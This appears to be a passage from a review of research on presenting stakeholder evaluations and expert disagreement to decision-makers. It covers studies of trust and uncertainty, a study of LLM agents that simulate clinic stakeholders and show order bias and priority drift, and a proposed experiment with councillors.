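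Showing disagreement about facts carries a different risk. In a 2013 experiment by Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke, 327 people read different news articles about vaccines and autism. Those who read claims for and against a link were less certain that vaccines don't cause autism, and more likely to think that experts were divided. The Sheffield researchers who discussed Stirling's proposals had worried about this kind of harm.

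Stating how many experts hold each view may not be enough to keep people from misjudging how much the experts agree. In 2016 Derek Koehler told participants exactly how many members of an expert panel were on each side of an issue. Participants who also read a comment from one expert on each side were worse at distinguishing issues on which the experts largely agreed from those on which they were split than participants who saw only the counts.

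Koehler's experiments concerned experts' opinions, but they suggest a problem with tables that give each stakeholder group a column. If one group contains 5% of residents and another 60%, equal columns may make them look equally large, even when the analyst prints the percentages above them. A small group might welcome the extra attention, but the analyst should still test whether readers understand how many people each column represents.

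Admitting uncertainty seems to damage trust less than officials often fear. In 2020, Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. People who saw a range around a figure, such as an unemployment rate, trusted the figure and its source only slightly less, if at all. Vague verbal warnings reduced trust more than numerical ranges did. The experiments tested uncertainty about single estimates rather than open disputes between experts, so the results are more reassuring about publishing margins of error than about publishing rival recommendations.

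### AI agents in the stakeholders' seats

StreetDesignAI and the agent that criticised the students' websites simulate stakeholders, which is quicker and cheaper than finding real ones. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026) tested in October whether such agents stick to the priorities of the people they represent.

In the first part of the study, three copies of a small language model played a clinic's intake staff, medical provider and scheduler. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and overtime from 1 to 9. The researchers expected each agent to give its own concern more relative weight than the other two agents did, so the intake agent, for example, would weight waiting time most heavily of the three. They checked this for each agent in four situations, for 12 comparisons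 in all.

The agents then revised their ratings over three rounds, either after seeing one another's scores or after both seeing the scores and exchanging arguments. In a third method, the researchers moved each agent's scores 35% of the way towards the group mean in every round, without the agents' input.

| | Own priority kept | Unclear | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any revision | 12 | 0 | 0 |
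| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging scores and arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After mechanical averaging | 12 | 0 | 0 |

Deliberation removed most of the differences that were the reason for having three agents, even though each agent's instructions repeated its role in every round. It also did not reliably produce agreement, because when overtime was heavy, the agents' weights ended up further apart than they had started. The agents also became less responsive to the clinic's circumstances. Before deliberation, a rise in patients' waiting times increased the importance they gave to waiting by 0.59 points on average. The increase was 0.29 after they exchanged scores and 0.19 after they exchanged arguments.

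The perfect result for averaging reflects arithmetic, not better judgement. Moving everyone 35% closer to the mean three times leaves 27% of the original gaps ($0.65^3$) and keeps everyone in the same order. Moving the agents all the way to the mean would have left no differences. Averaging did what it was supposed to do, and anyone can work backwards from the result to the original ratings, which nobody can do after a discussion between agents.

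In the second part, agents speaking for patients, physicians and hospital managers chose between ways of running an emergency department. Each choice was between shorter waits and fewer opening hours for a minor injuries unit. The answers depended heavily on which option came first. The larger of two models picked the first option in 69% to 82% of cases, depending on its role, although the order should not have affected the answer. When Boresta and colleagues swapped the options, the agent playing a patient chose the same one only 35% of the time. Adding the waiting times and opening hours to the order of the options improved predictions of an agent's choices in only two of six combinations of model and role.

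On easy questions, where one option had both shorter waits and fewer opening hours, the larger model always chose correctly, while the smaller model got six of 30 wrong. Both models are small enough to run on a researcher's own computer, and the strongest current models may be more consistent. Even consistent answers would not show that an agent's choices match what patients want, because the study had no human participants for comparison.

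These results favour keeping the ratings that simulated stakeholders give before any discussion, as Wu and colleagues' study of simulated app users also suggested. An analyst should present every pair of options in both orders and discard answers that change with the order. The ratings may still help find objections that nobody had thought of, but they are a poor source of weights for a formula, because an error caused by the order of two options would look the same as a patient's preference.

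### The missing comparison

None of these studies gave comparable decision-makers the same decision and varied only whether they saw a combined score or separate evaluations. Wang and colleagues compared separate ratings with a chatbot. Han and Martelaro compared objections against both prompts and unaided review. The politicians had a score and heard about conflicts, but nobody assigned some to the score and others to the conflicts. Dawes compared formulas with unaided judgement on questions that had a right answer.

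Researchers could test this with the street example by randomly assigning councillors to see only the means, only the four columns, both, or only the Pareto front. Each councillor would choose a design and explain the choice to residents. The researchers could not mark A or B as correct, but they could check whether councillors knew which group would lose under A, whether anyone chose a dominated design, and whether people made the same choice a month later with the columns in a different order. They could also ask members of group 4 whether they accepted the decision and the reasons for it.

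Such a test would need many more people than most of these studies had. If 60% of councillors who saw only the means chose A, and 40% of those who saw the columns did, researchers would need about 95 people in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to measure whether councillors knew that group 4 would lose under A, because seeing the columns might make them aware of the loss without changing how often they chose A.
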